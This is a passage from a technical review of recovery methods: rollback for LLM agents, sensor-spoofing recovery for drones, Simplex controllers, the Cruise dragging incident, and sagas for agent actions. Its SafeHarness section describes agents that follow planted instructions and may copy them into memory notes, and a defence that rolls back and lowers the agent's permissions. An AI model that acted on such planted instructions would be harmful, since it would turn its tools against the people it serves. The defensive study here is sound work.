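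The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks of their own, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, a checking program showed the agent the first requirement it had failed. The agent ran on GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
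| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding without the note did worse than not rewinding. This fits the argument about repeated faults, because the agent lost both its work and the information about why that work had failed. Restoring the conversation but not the files did worst, and left the agent with files that didn't match the restored conversation.

In one task, the agent had to repair software for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. Without rewinding, the agent made new damaged files, but they weren't identical to the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. A version that started over after each failure recovered the original files every time but lost the repaired software, and it had met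 8 requirements after 26 restarts. AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, noted the wrong setting and met all 10.

The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks by other researchers, where completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The paper's own tasks favour rewinding because a careless step often destroys something that a later requirement needs. The agent also had a reliable checker, and most working agents have nothing comparable. Even with the checker, AgentRewind rescued only 30% of 50 runs that had already reached a dead end, compared with 8% for agents that carried on.

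*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes a similar system, with more attention to what the agent may remember. The agent's memory has four parts: the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason the latest attempt failed. It leaves out the current situation because a rollback can make a statement such as "the new price list is in the folder" false, and an agent that still believed it would skip necessary work.

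This system also doesn't let the agent decide alone. The agent can ask for a rollback, but a separate review by the same language model decides whether to roll back. By default, a review also takes place every four to eight steps, or sooner if the previous one found signs of trouble.

On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, an agent running on the DeepSeek-V3 model completed 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method. It completed 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with reflection alone, and 76.8% with both. The combined system rolled back about once per task. An older method that rolled back about three times per task completed only 53.5%, fewer than with no recovery. On one set of general research questions with a stronger model, however, an agent that reflected without rolling back scored two percentage points higher than the combined system.

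Neither system undoes effects outside the restored environment. AgentRewind avoids repeating calls made before the return point because it reads their results from its log. But the price-list agent sent its email at 9:07, after the return point, so the restored agent can learn about it only from the note. A language model writes that note and may omit the email. It would be safer for an ordinary program to add a list of all outside actions from the log. The restored agent would then read that its earlier conversion used a wrong rate, that someone has corrected the table, and that one customer has already received the wrong prices.

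### Fewer permissions after a rollback

A note from the failed attempt is useful after an ordinary mistake but may be harmful after an attack, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction could copy it into the note. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the agent's memory in the checkpoint, so that a rollback removes whatever the attacker put there.

SafeHarness checks each action before it runs. If it concludes that a planted instruction probably caused the action, it blocks the action, restores the latest checkpoint and lowers the agent's permissions by one level:

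| Level | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|
| 0 | All tools |
| 1 | All except destructive tools, such as one that deletes a database |
| 2 | As level 1, but no network tools |
| 3 | Tools that read or write |
| 4 | Tools that only read |

After a set number of safe actions in a row, for example five, the agent moves back up one level. An agent at level 4 would need twenty safe actions to regain all its tools.

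This changes what the agent can do even if its policy stays the same. But the fixed order of the levels may not match the fault. If email counts as a network tool, the price-list agent's first rollback would remove only its destructive tools, which had nothing to do with the problem, and the agent could still email customers. It could also regain a level by reading five files, which takes seconds and doesn't show that its emails are now correct. The shop would do better to block email immediately and allow it again when the checker has passed the new price list.

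In tests with simulated tools, some with attacks and some without, SafeHarness reduced the share of unsafe runs from 51.2% to 28.7% for a simple agent on DeepSeek-V3.2, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. In a setup where a second agent criticised the first one's actions, completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9% with SafeHarness. These figures are for the whole system, including filters on incoming text and checks before each action, so they don't measure how much the rollback or the lower permissions contributed.

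### When to stop retrying

Each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is lasting. Suppose half of all faults are temporary, such as a brief service outage, and a retry succeeds 90% of the time for these but only 5% of the time for lasting faults. The first retry then has about a 48% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 13% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 6% chance. If nothing has changed in the meantime, more than one or two retries are rarely worth the risk.

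A limit on repeated failures stops an agent that is stuck on one problem, but it may not stop one that keeps failing in different ways. In the AgentRewind experiments, a run ended when the same requirement was the first to fail in five consecutive submissions. In the astronomy task, the failures kept varying, and one version restarted 26 times. A limit on total attempts would have ended that run earlier.

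Like the halt flag, the counter belongs outside the recovery boundary, or every rollback would reset it.

The agent also needs a rule for what to do when it reaches its rollback limit. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* gives each task a fixed number of rollbacks, and when they run out, the agent continues from its current state. That is reasonable in a simulation, where the worst result is a failed task. The price-list agent should stop and wait for a person, because every further attempt could send a customer another wrong list. The shop can also limit the damage by having its mail server accept no more than one price list per customer per day, however often the agent restarts.

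## Recovery in machines that are already moving

When the price-list agent runs out of retries, it can stop and wait for a person, but a drone in flight keeps moving while its software loads a saved position. The drone's recovery therefore has to end in a safe physical condition.

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 30 papers, defines recovery as moving a system from a physical state that fails a test to one that passes it. Engineers write the test beforehand, for example "on the hard shoulder, with a speed of zero". Several of the surveyed methods treat recovery as a planning problem. They search for a series of commands that starts from the machine's present state, obeys its physics, keeps every state along the way safe and ends in a state that passes the test. If no such series exists, the recovery has started too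 late.

### Working out where the machine is now

Any such plan needs the machine's present state, and if a sensor has failed, the software has to calculate part of it by roll-forward. Sridhar and colleagues give the equation for a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the present command:

x̂(k) = Aᴺ x̄(k − N) + Σ Aⁱ⁻¹ B u(k − i), summed over i = 1 to N

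x̄(k − N) is the checkpoint, saved N time steps ago, and x̂(k) is the estimate of the present state. The matrix A describes how the state changes in one step without a command, and B describes what a command adds. The first term carries the old state forward N steps. The sum adds the effect of each logged command u, carried forward from the moment the machine executed it.

Suppose a drone was at the 100-metre mark two seconds ago, flying at 10 metres per second. On command, it accelerated at 1 m/s² for one second, then held its speed for another second. Without the command, it would now be at 120 metres. The acceleration added half a metre in the first second and another metre in the next, so the drone is now at 121.5 metres, flying at 11 metres per second.

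Sensors normally correct small errors many times a second, but roll-forward works without that correction, so the errors grow. If the saved speed was wrong by e_v and the model misses a constant acceleration e_a, perhaps from a steady wind, the position error after t seconds is

error = e_v × t + ½ × e_a × t²

After ten seconds, a speed error of 0.2 m/s contributes 2 metres of position error and a missed acceleration of 0.05 m/s² contributes 2.5 metres, for a total of 4.5 metres.

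| Time since the checkpoint | Error from speed | Error from acceleration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |
| 10 seconds | 2.0 m | 2.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 20 seconds | 4.0 m | 10.0 m | 14.0 m |
| 30 seconds | 6.0 m | 22.5 m | 28.5 m |

Roll-forward therefore suits short interruptions, such as a car losing its satellite signal in a tunnel. Sridhar and colleagues calculate a maximum duration from the largest error the machine can tolerate. When an anomaly lasts longer than that, their software stops using the estimate and brings the machine to a safe stop. If the drone above can tolerate an error of 5 metres, it reaches the limit 10.7 seconds after the checkpoint. So if the newest usable checkpoint is already four seconds old when the alarm comes, fewer than seven seconds remain, and the safe stop must also fit into that time if it depends on the same estimate.

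### DeLorean and the corrupted sensors

An error in one sensor doesn't make the others useless. A drone with a false satellite position may still have a working barometer, which measures its height. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes DeLorean, a system based on this idea. It protects drones and ground robots from attackers who send false satellite signals, disturb a gyroscope with sound or distort a compass reading with magnetic fields, possibly all at once.

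DeLorean works in five steps:

1. It records the vehicle's estimated physical state in a window of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. If the window ends without an alarm, DeLorean keeps it, starts the next one, and deletes the older window when the new one is complete.
2. A separate detector compares the measured state with a prediction and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. DeLorean then stops recording, throws away the unfinished window and keeps the one before it.
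3. It works out which sensors are corrupted. For each quantity, such as height or turning rate, it checks how much the value has jumped between recent time steps. If two successive jumps both exceed a threshold, it blames the sensor behind that quantity. The researchers set the thresholds from 15 to 25 flights or drives without attacks, at the median jump plus three standard deviations.
4. It rebuilds the present state. Healthy sensors supply live readings, and roll-forward from the saved window fills in the rest.
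5. A recovery controller steers by this rebuilt state until the attack is over.

The researchers chose the window length by measuring how long a careful attack could evade the detector. Attacks on the satellite receiver went undetected longest, at 15 to 18 seconds. But a window as long as the detection delay can still contain false data. If an attack begins late in one window and triggers the alarm in the next, the last part of the window DeLorean keeps is corrupted. In one test, a slowly growing attack began 10 seconds into a simulated flight and triggered the alarm at 25 seconds, by which time the saved window contained false data. The drone still recovered, because the attack had moved it only 3.28 metres off course. Rolling forward from the start of the saved window would have avoided the false data, but it would have required a longer roll-forward and caused more drift.

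A comparison with an older method, which the paper calls LQR-O, shows the benefit of the third step. After an alarm, LQR-O ignores every sensor and relies only on the saved history. The researchers corrupted the satellite receiver and accelerometer of a real drone during take-off, when it was meant to climb to 10 metres. Without live readings, LQR-O estimated that the drone was below 10 metres when it was already higher, and the drone climbed to 18 metres. During a second attack, at landing, the descent took about 20 seconds longer than planned and the drone landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar flight with DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its path during the first attack and landed where it should.

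The researchers also ran 100 simulated missions per vehicle with each of four methods. Two of these, SSR and PID-Piper, use a model of the vehicle to calculate corrected sensor readings or motor commands. The table shows the share of successful missions.

| Types of sensor attacked | SSR | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
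| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 (all) | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

When an attack corrupts every sensor, DeLorean has no healthy ones left to use and performs the same as LQR-O. The paper's overall recovery rate of 93% is an average over attacks of all sizes, so it would be higher where attackers usually corrupt only one sensor and lower where they usually corrupt all five. On four real vehicles, the average recovery rate was 92.5%, with no crashes.

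A mission counted as a success if the vehicle ended up within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. This is reasonable for a drone landing in a field, but a delivery drone that lands 9 metres from a doorstep may be in the road. The researchers had no equipment for sending false signals, so they emulated the attacks by changing the readings in software, which leaves out any physical side effects of a real attack.

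Dash and colleagues assume that the vehicle starts in a place free of attacks, so the first window is clean, that the attacker can't control the environment, such as the wind, and that the route has no obstacles or some other system avoids them. The third assumption is a large one in a city, where a drone that climbs 8 metres too high or drifts a few metres sideways may hit a building or a power line. Recovery also used 14% to 22% more battery on the real vehicles, which matters if a drone is already low on charge.

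Later work has mostly tried to make the recovery itself obey more rules. *SpecGuard*, published later in 2024 by Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, trains a recovery controller by trial and error to respect limits on altitude, speed and permitted area while some of the sensors give false readings. The researchers report a 92% success rate with no crashes or stalls, about twice that of earlier methods. This rate is not directly comparable to DeLorean's 93%, because the two studies used different tests.

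### Handing over to a simpler controller

DeLorean deals with bad sensors, but the program that flies the machine can also be at fault, and then knowing the machine's position accurately doesn't help much. Engineers have used the Simplex architecture against this problem since the 1990s. It has three parts: an advanced controller that does the job well but that nobody has fully verified, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses between them.

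The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The decision module looks at the machine only at intervals, and in between the advanced controller may do anything the machine is physically able to do. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a condition with two parts. The advanced controller may stay in charge only if

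- every state the machine could reach before the next check is safe, and
- every state it could be in at the next check is one from which the fallback controller can still keep it safe.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 15 metres per second, the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the module checks every 0.2 seconds. Braking from the present speed takes 22.5 metres. If the wall is 25 metres away, a module that considered only the present stopping distance would leave the advanced controller in charge. But a faulty controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car would then be 21.9 metres from the wall at 15.6 metres per second, and it would need 24.3 metres to stop. It would hit the wall at almost 5 metres per second, even though the fallback controller braked correctly. The two-part condition requires the module to switch at 27.4 metres, when the car could still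 stop with 4.9 metres to spare.

A software agent can return to its last safe decision state after passing it, but a moving car can't simply back up along the road, so its decision module has to detect that state before the car leaves it.

To apply the condition, engineers need to know the region from which the fallback controller can recover. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to find it. For simple machines, Lyapunov's method gives a region that is always smaller than the true one, so it errs on the safe side. Computing every reachable state is more general but may need more memory and time than a small onboard computer has. For machines in complicated surroundings, engineers may have to settle for simple limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles.

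Nesti and colleagues treat a neural network as the untrusted advanced controller. They built versions of the system for a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright and for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They used the Lyapunov method for the pendulum and an envelope for the rover. The neural network and the safety functions ran on the same chip, but a thin layer of software kept them apart and gave the safety side control of the sensors and motors. This separation also guards against delays, because hardware that speeds up neural networks is fast on average but sometimes slow, and a correct command can arrive too late to keep the pendulum upright. The researchers report that the fallback prevented faults from the learned controller in both systems. City traffic is very different, though, because the region of safe recovery changes whenever another road user moves.

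A machine with several controllers may have to switch more than one of them to a fallback at the same time. Phan and colleagues studied a rover whose planner chooses destinations and whose navigator steers. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. This works only if the navigator keeps to an energy budget on the way, which only its fallback guarantees. Both therefore have to switch together, because if only the planner switched, the rover could run out of power even with each controller working as designed.

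Simplex also needs accurate sensors. Lu and colleagues describe a version in which only the advanced controller can fail and the sensor readings stay correct. If false satellite signals make the car appear 50 metres further from the wall than it is, the decision module will apply a correct condition to the wrong distance.

### Blending two sets of commands

A sudden switch to backup commands can cause trouble, for instance when it takes control away from a pilot in a steep turn without warning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that instead mixes the pilot's commands with the backup commands, using more of the backup commands as the aircraft approaches a limit.

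The method uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the machine is safe and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. Guardrails computes it by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state for a fixed number of seconds. It takes the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path. It also measures how far inside a small region, already known to be safe, the manoeuvre ends. The lower of these two values is the margin h. The command to the aircraft is then

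command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. With β = 1, the backup commands make up 5% of the mixture at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at a margin of 0. If h drops below zero, λ stays at 1.

The researchers tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for experiments. A human pilot flew 14 test points over five flights and tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In one test the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed within both limits.

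In another test, the load on the pilot had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. The researchers enforced this by capping the command, since the load follows the command closely. The measured load still went over by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds with a slight delay. The researchers counted this as a success, which it was for the pilot's comfort. But the mathematical guarantee holds for the model, which treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind and assumed that the load would never overshoot. An engineer who needs a firm limit of 4 g would need to set the cap lower.

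In earlier tests, the system stopped a small four-rotor drone flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence. In both cases the system was given a fixed limit in advance, either a fence or an altitude ceiling. A drone flying among buildings and birds would have to detect its limits with the same sensors that might be failing.

### How many seconds of wrong output a machine can survive

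All of these methods take time, during which the machine may act on wrong commands. Chen, Xiao and colleagues, in *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule*, argue that this is often acceptable. An aircraft has inertia, and its controls already cope with gusts of wind, so a short burst of bad commands won't push it out of its safe range. They propose a guarantee called bounded-time recovery, under which a system may produce wrong outputs for at most R seconds after a fault and must then produce correct ones until another fault occurs.

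R follows from the physics. Suppose a drone hovers 10 metres from a wall when a faulty computer commands it to accelerate towards the wall at 3 m/s². Once a healthy computer takes over, the drone can brake at the same rate, so braking takes as much distance as accelerating did. If the fault lasts D seconds, the drone needs 3D² metres in total, so D can be at most 1.8 seconds. If the drone starts four times as far away, at 40 metres, the limit only doubles, to about 3.7 seconds.

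An attacker who controls several of the drone's computers can make matters worse by letting them fail one after another. Each new fault allows another R seconds of wrong output. If up to f computers can fail, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend

R = D / f

If two failures are possible, the drone near the wall has to recover from each within 0.9 seconds. That time has to cover detecting the fault, proving it to the other computers and moving the work to healthy ones. Working out a new plan for dividing the work during the flight could take too long, so the proposal is to calculate all the plans beforehand. A plan can also drop less important tasks, such as in-flight entertainment on an aircraft that has lost a computer.

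Chen and colleagues only sketched such a system in 2015 and listed the problems they hadn't solved, including how to prove to other computers that a message never arrived. Lu and colleagues describe a method that uses the same reserve of time differently. It restarts parts of a controller at moments when inertia will keep the machine safe until the restart is complete, even if an attacker is steering it towards danger. A restart removes an intruder from the computer's working memory, which makes it close to an ordinary rollback. It is possible in mid-flight only because the machine can stay safe for a few seconds without proper control.

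### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise collision

A car on a public road usually ends a recovery in a minimal risk condition. Standard J3016, from SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. With some automated systems, a human driver is responsible for getting the car there, but a driverless taxi has to do it alone.

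Where the car should stop depends on what has gone wrong. Under R157, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds and then slows down in its lane, at no more than 4 m/s² and with its hazard lights on. Stopping in the lane requires little of a system that may be failing, but it can leave the car standing in traffic. Pulling over gets the car out of the way of other vehicles, but it has to steer and judge its surroundings correctly after something has gone wrong.

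On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco got this judgement wrong. A human driver in the next lane had hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She was seriously injured.

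Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report that it filed with the US road safety regulator in November 2023. Cruise and its owner General Motors also commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which was published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to both accounts, the car's software had classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the software was designed to move the car out of traffic if it could still drive. If the software had recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have stayed where it was.

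Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify them as part of a person or track them. The dragging ended only because the software detected that a wheel was turning abnormally and treated this as a fault in the car. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that there had been some kind of impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

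The car had already come to a stable stop, but it moved again because its software rated another state as better. The plan would have passed a test such as "at the roadside, with a speed of zero", which does not check for a person under the car. The decision to move also relied on the car's model of its surroundings, and a collision is strong evidence that this model was wrong a moment earlier. A car that stays put unnecessarily blocks a lane and may be hit from behind, which can be dangerous, but one that moves without knowing what it has hit can kill someone who survived the first impact. It would be safer to require positive evidence that the space around and under the car is clear, or a decision by a person who has looked at the camera images, before the car moves again.

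Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare is unlikely to show up in ordinary test driving.

### Robots that retrace their steps

Some machines can recover by physically reversing their movements. A robot arm that has pushed a peg into the wrong hole can pull it out along the same path and try again. Laursen, Schultz and Ellekilde developed this idea for factory robots in *Automatic Error Recovery in Robot Assembly Operations Using Reverse Execution* (2015). After an error, the robot runs its assembly program backwards to an earlier step and then forwards again. The second attempt may succeed without any change to the program, because small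 differences in the parts' positions can decide whether they fit.

But reversing the motion doesn't always reverse its effect:

| Action | If the arm retraces its motion | What might work |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts a peg into a loose hole | The peg comes out | Retracing |
| Pushes a box across a table with one finger | The finger withdraws and the box stays | Pushing from the other side |
| Snaps a plastic cover shut | The arm pulls on a locked catch and may break it | A separate step that releases the catch |
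| Pours water into a cup | The jug returns upright, almost empty | Pouring the water back, if it is still clean |
| Drops a glass | The empty gripper returns to where it was | Nothing |

In the middle rows, the way back is a different action, which somebody has to program or the robot has to learn. The programmer also has to know which row an action belongs to, and that can change during the task. For example, the first row no longer applies once glue has set around the peg.

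A return path can also be dangerous even when the outward path was safe. An arm that reached into a cabinet with an empty gripper may hit the frame on the way out because it is now holding a pan. If it has closed the cabinet door in the meantime, the old path runs through the door. A person may have stepped into the space the arm crossed ten seconds ago. The robot therefore has to check the return path against its current surroundings and load, as it would for any new movement. An arm that was swinging a full bucket smoothly may also spill it by stopping abruptly to turn back.

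Phan and colleagues' rover can rely on retracing its path because its designers proved that returning to the last power station never takes more energy than the rover has used since leaving it. The rover can therefore safely continue as long as its remaining charge is greater than the charge used since the station, with a margin for the next decision period. The guarantee would fail on a steep hill, where a rover that used hardly any energy rolling down from a station would need far more to climb back.

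When designers can't prove that a way back exists, a robot can try to learn whether one does. In *Leave No Trace* (2018), Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together, one to perform a task and one to return the robot to its starting state. The second also learned to estimate its chance of success. If the estimate fell too low, the robot broke off the task and went back while it still could. In simulations, this reduced how often a person had to reset the robot and how often its actions led to states it couldn't return from. But the estimate comes from experience, so it is least reliable in new situations, such as when a robot that has handled only plastic cups picks up a glass one that could break.

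## Delaying or compensating for effects outside the system

A robot arm can sometimes retrace its path, but rolling back a system that has sent an email doesn't undo the email, because the receiver isn't rolled back with it. Elnozahy and colleagues, in their survey of rollback recovery, call this the output-commit problem. Before a system sends an output, it therefore has to make sure that no later recovery will return it to a state from before the output.

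### Holding an output until its state is confirmed

If the system only has to guard against crashes, it can save its state, or write its log to disk, just before it sends. This adds little overhead. If the system then crashes, it recovers to a state that includes the decision to send.

Saving doesn't help against a wrong decision, because the saved copy contains the same mistake. The system instead has to hold the output for the longest detection delay, until the state behind it is confirmed. Suppose the shop's checker never needs more than 15 minutes to detect an error. The email from 9:07 is then scheduled to leave the outbox at 9:22. When the alarm comes at 9:20, the software deletes the email, and the customer never sees the wrong prices.

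This protection also delays every correct email by 15 minutes. If a task requires the agent to send five emails, each after a reply to the previous one, the delays add up to 75 minutes. Messages between agents that can all roll back together don't have to wait, so the delay applies only to what leaves the group.

Like the halt flag, the outbox should be outside the recovery boundary, or a rollback could put already-sent emails back in the queue. With a separate outbox, the recovery software deletes only the entries the agent wrote after the return point.

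When detection delays have no firm maximum, a designer can weigh the cost of waiting against the harm from faulty messages. Let p be the share of messages that are faulty, H the harm each of those does, c the cost of one minute's delay and m the mean detection delay. If delays follow the exponential distribution, holding every message for h minutes has an expected cost of

c × h + p × H × e^(−h/m)

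The expected cost per message is lowest when the holding time is h = m × ln(pH / cm), or zero if pH is smaller than cm. If one message in a hundred is faulty (p), each faulty message does $50 of harm (H), delay costs a cent per minute (c) and the mean detection delay is 10 minutes (m), the best holding time is about 16 minutes. This reduces the expected cost from 50 cents per message to 26. The "undo send" button in many email programs is meant for a person who notices a mistake right after clicking, and it holds a message for 30 seconds at most. The same checker would catch only 5% of faulty messages in that time.

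### Drafts, copies and dry runs

Holding an email is one form of staging, which means preparing an action without letting it take effect. *Safe Transactional Execution and Reversible Staging for Autonomous Agent Actions* describes a design for agent software that combines several forms. The software puts the agent's changes to local files in an isolated area, records how to undo each call to an outside service, and defers irreversible events. A person or an automatic check then reviews all pending changes in one list before any of them takes effect.

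| Method | What the agent does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Writes an email and leaves the sending to someone else | The reviewer approves it without reading it |
| Scheduled action | Dates a payment for tomorrow, so that the shop can cancel it today | The amount owed changes overnight |
| Sandbox | Makes the change on a copy of the system | The copy has no real customers to reveal the problem |
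| Dry run | Asks a service to check a command without carrying it out | The command is valid but wrong |

A sandbox must also have no working passwords for real services, because a copy of the shop's system with a valid mail password sends real email.

An agent can't stage an action if it needs the real response to continue. It can't plan around a flight until the airline has confirmed the seat, and it can't negotiate with a supplier who hasn't received the offer. If it guesses the response and is wrong, it has to redo everything that depended on the guess. It also can't hold a bid for a 15-minute check when the auction closes in two minutes.

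Some services let the agent reserve first and confirm later. For example, a card authorisation sets money aside without transferring it, and the seller can release it. The agent learns whether the service accepted the request, and can usually cancel for free until the reservation expires. If a service doesn't offer this, the action has to take effect, and the remaining option is to compensate for it afterwards.

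### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave compensation a fixed structure in a 1987 paper, *Sagas*. Their problem was the database transaction that runs for hours and keeps everyone else waiting for the data it has locked. They proposed splitting the long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga:

1. The designer divides the work into transactions T₁ to Tₙ and writes a compensation Cᵢ for each one that may need it.
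2. The system runs T₁, T₂ and so on. Each commits on its own and releases its locks.
3. If every transaction commits, the saga is complete.
4. If Tⱼ fails, the database undoes Tⱼ itself, because it hasn't committed. The system then runs Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂ and so on down to C₁.

Compensations run in reverse order because later steps often build on earlier ones. Other people can see a transaction's result and act on it before the compensation runs. If an agent books the last hotel room and cancels an hour later, the hotel may have turned a guest away in the meantime.

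Step 4 assumes that the system knows whether Tⱼ took effect. Outside a database, the reply confirming this can get lost, as when an agent stops while an email is in flight. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of recovery in agents that use tools, includes such lost replies and runs each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. On its final set of 12 tasks, agents passed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases where they had passed the normal run. In two of the workflows, a script that first checked with the remote service whether the action had gone through avoided a needless repeat in all 40 simulated cases. Because the check was scripted, this result doesn't show that a language model would make it unprompted.

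A compensation can also fail. If each of five compensations independently succeeds 98% of the time, all five succeed only about 90% of the time. The system can retry, using an idempotency key so that a refund doesn't go through twice. If a compensation keeps failing because of a bug in its code, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest running an alternate version, as in a recovery block, or having a programmer correct it by hand. Until the compensation succeeds, the saga is neither complete nor undone, and the system has to record in its log which steps are still open.

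### A trip that falls through

Suppose the shop's agent books a trip to a supplier on 1 June. The flight leaves on 22 June.

| Time | Transaction | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | T₁: books a flight for $400 | Cancel, free for 24 hours, then $150 |
| 10:05 | T₂: books three hotel nights for $360 | Cancel, free until 15 June, then $120 |
| 10:10 | T₃: emails the supplier the arrival time | Send a correction |
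| 10:15 | T₄: tries to book the connecting train and fails, because the line is closed that week | None needed |

The agent sends the correction and cancels the hotel and flight, and the shop gets all its money back. But the supplier read the first email at 10:12 and paid $80 for a meeting room that she can't cancel. The correction keeps her from waiting for a visitor who isn't coming. It doesn't return her $80, but the shop could reimburse her.

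Sending the email last would have avoided this. It was the hardest step to undo, and none of the bookings depended on it. The 15-minute outbox would also have held the email long enough to cancel it, since the train booking failed five minutes after the agent wrote it.

If a different train was available and all the bookings succeeded, but the agent had misread the date of the visit, the cost depends on when somebody notices. Excluding the train ticket, cancelling costs nothing on 1 June, $150 on 3 June and $270 on 18 June. The free-cancellation deadline works like a rollback window that the airline or hotel sets. A check that takes two days would miss the flight's deadline but meet the hotel's.

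Reverse order is necessary only between steps that depend on each other, and following it strictly can make matters worse near a deadline. Say it is 9:55 on 2 June, five minutes before the flight's free cancellation ends, and the mail server is down. A system that has to send the correction first will lose $150. Cancelling the flight doesn't depend on the email, so the agent should cancel it immediately.

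### SagaLLM and compensations written by a language model

In a classic saga, programmers write every compensation in advance. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has language models write them instead. The system turns a task into a network of steps and gives each step one agent to carry it out and another to compensate for it. A separate validation agent checks each result before the system accepts it. After a failure, the system uses a record of the dependencies between steps to find the affected ones, then compensates for them in reverse order.

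Chang and Geng's main example is also a trip, from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. In the first version of the paper, the system cancels a flight "with applicable fees" and stores every cancellation policy and deadline. In the published version, cancelling the flight brings a refund, clears the confirmation number and restores the budget. Restoring the full $5,000 is correct only if the refund is complete; after a $150 fee, the system would plan with money it no longer has. It would also need the old confirmation number, at least in its log, to pursue a missing refund.

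In the published paper, Chang and Geng require that a failed series of steps return the system to its original state, which assumes that every step has a working inverse. They leave formally verifying compensations written by a language model to future work.

The experiments tested planning, not live bookings. In one of the four problems, friends have to reach a wedding by 3:00 p.m., and at 1:00 p.m. an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. The language model DeepSeek R1, working alone, wrote a new plan in which a driver named Pat set off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a log that later plans can't alter, and recalculates only the rest of a journey:

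new travel time = time elapsed + M × time remaining

If Pat is 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive when traffic becomes three times slower (M = 3), the trip takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. This is forward recovery because the 10 minutes Pat has already spent cannot be undone.

Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also describe the plan from another model, o1, as feasible. They compare individual plans and give no success rate over repeated runs, so the study provides little evidence of how often compensation works.

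In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) adapted SagaLLM's list of compensations and compared it with having no safeguard in a simulation of customer service, using six language models in three lines of business. They scored how well the agent did its task.

| Business | Models that scored higher with the compensation list | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.66 to 0.57 |
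| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.46 to 0.21 |
| Telecom | 2 of 6 | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.33 to 0.19 |

Most of the models that did best without a safeguard did worse with one. Kang and colleagues warn that their adaptation isn't a validated copy of SagaLLM and that the score doesn't measure prevented harm. An agent that completes fewer tasks could still do less damage.

Their own system distinguishes exact inverses, inverses that work only under a condition, and compensations that leave a loss, such as a fee. The flight booking in the example has a conditional inverse for 24 hours and after that only a compensation with a loss. An agent therefore has to check an action's class again before undoing it, because the class may have changed since the agent acted.

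### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

Compensation is easier when the agent works on a system that records its own configuration. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that repair failures in cloud services without human help. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, a third tries a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it doesn't help.

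STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

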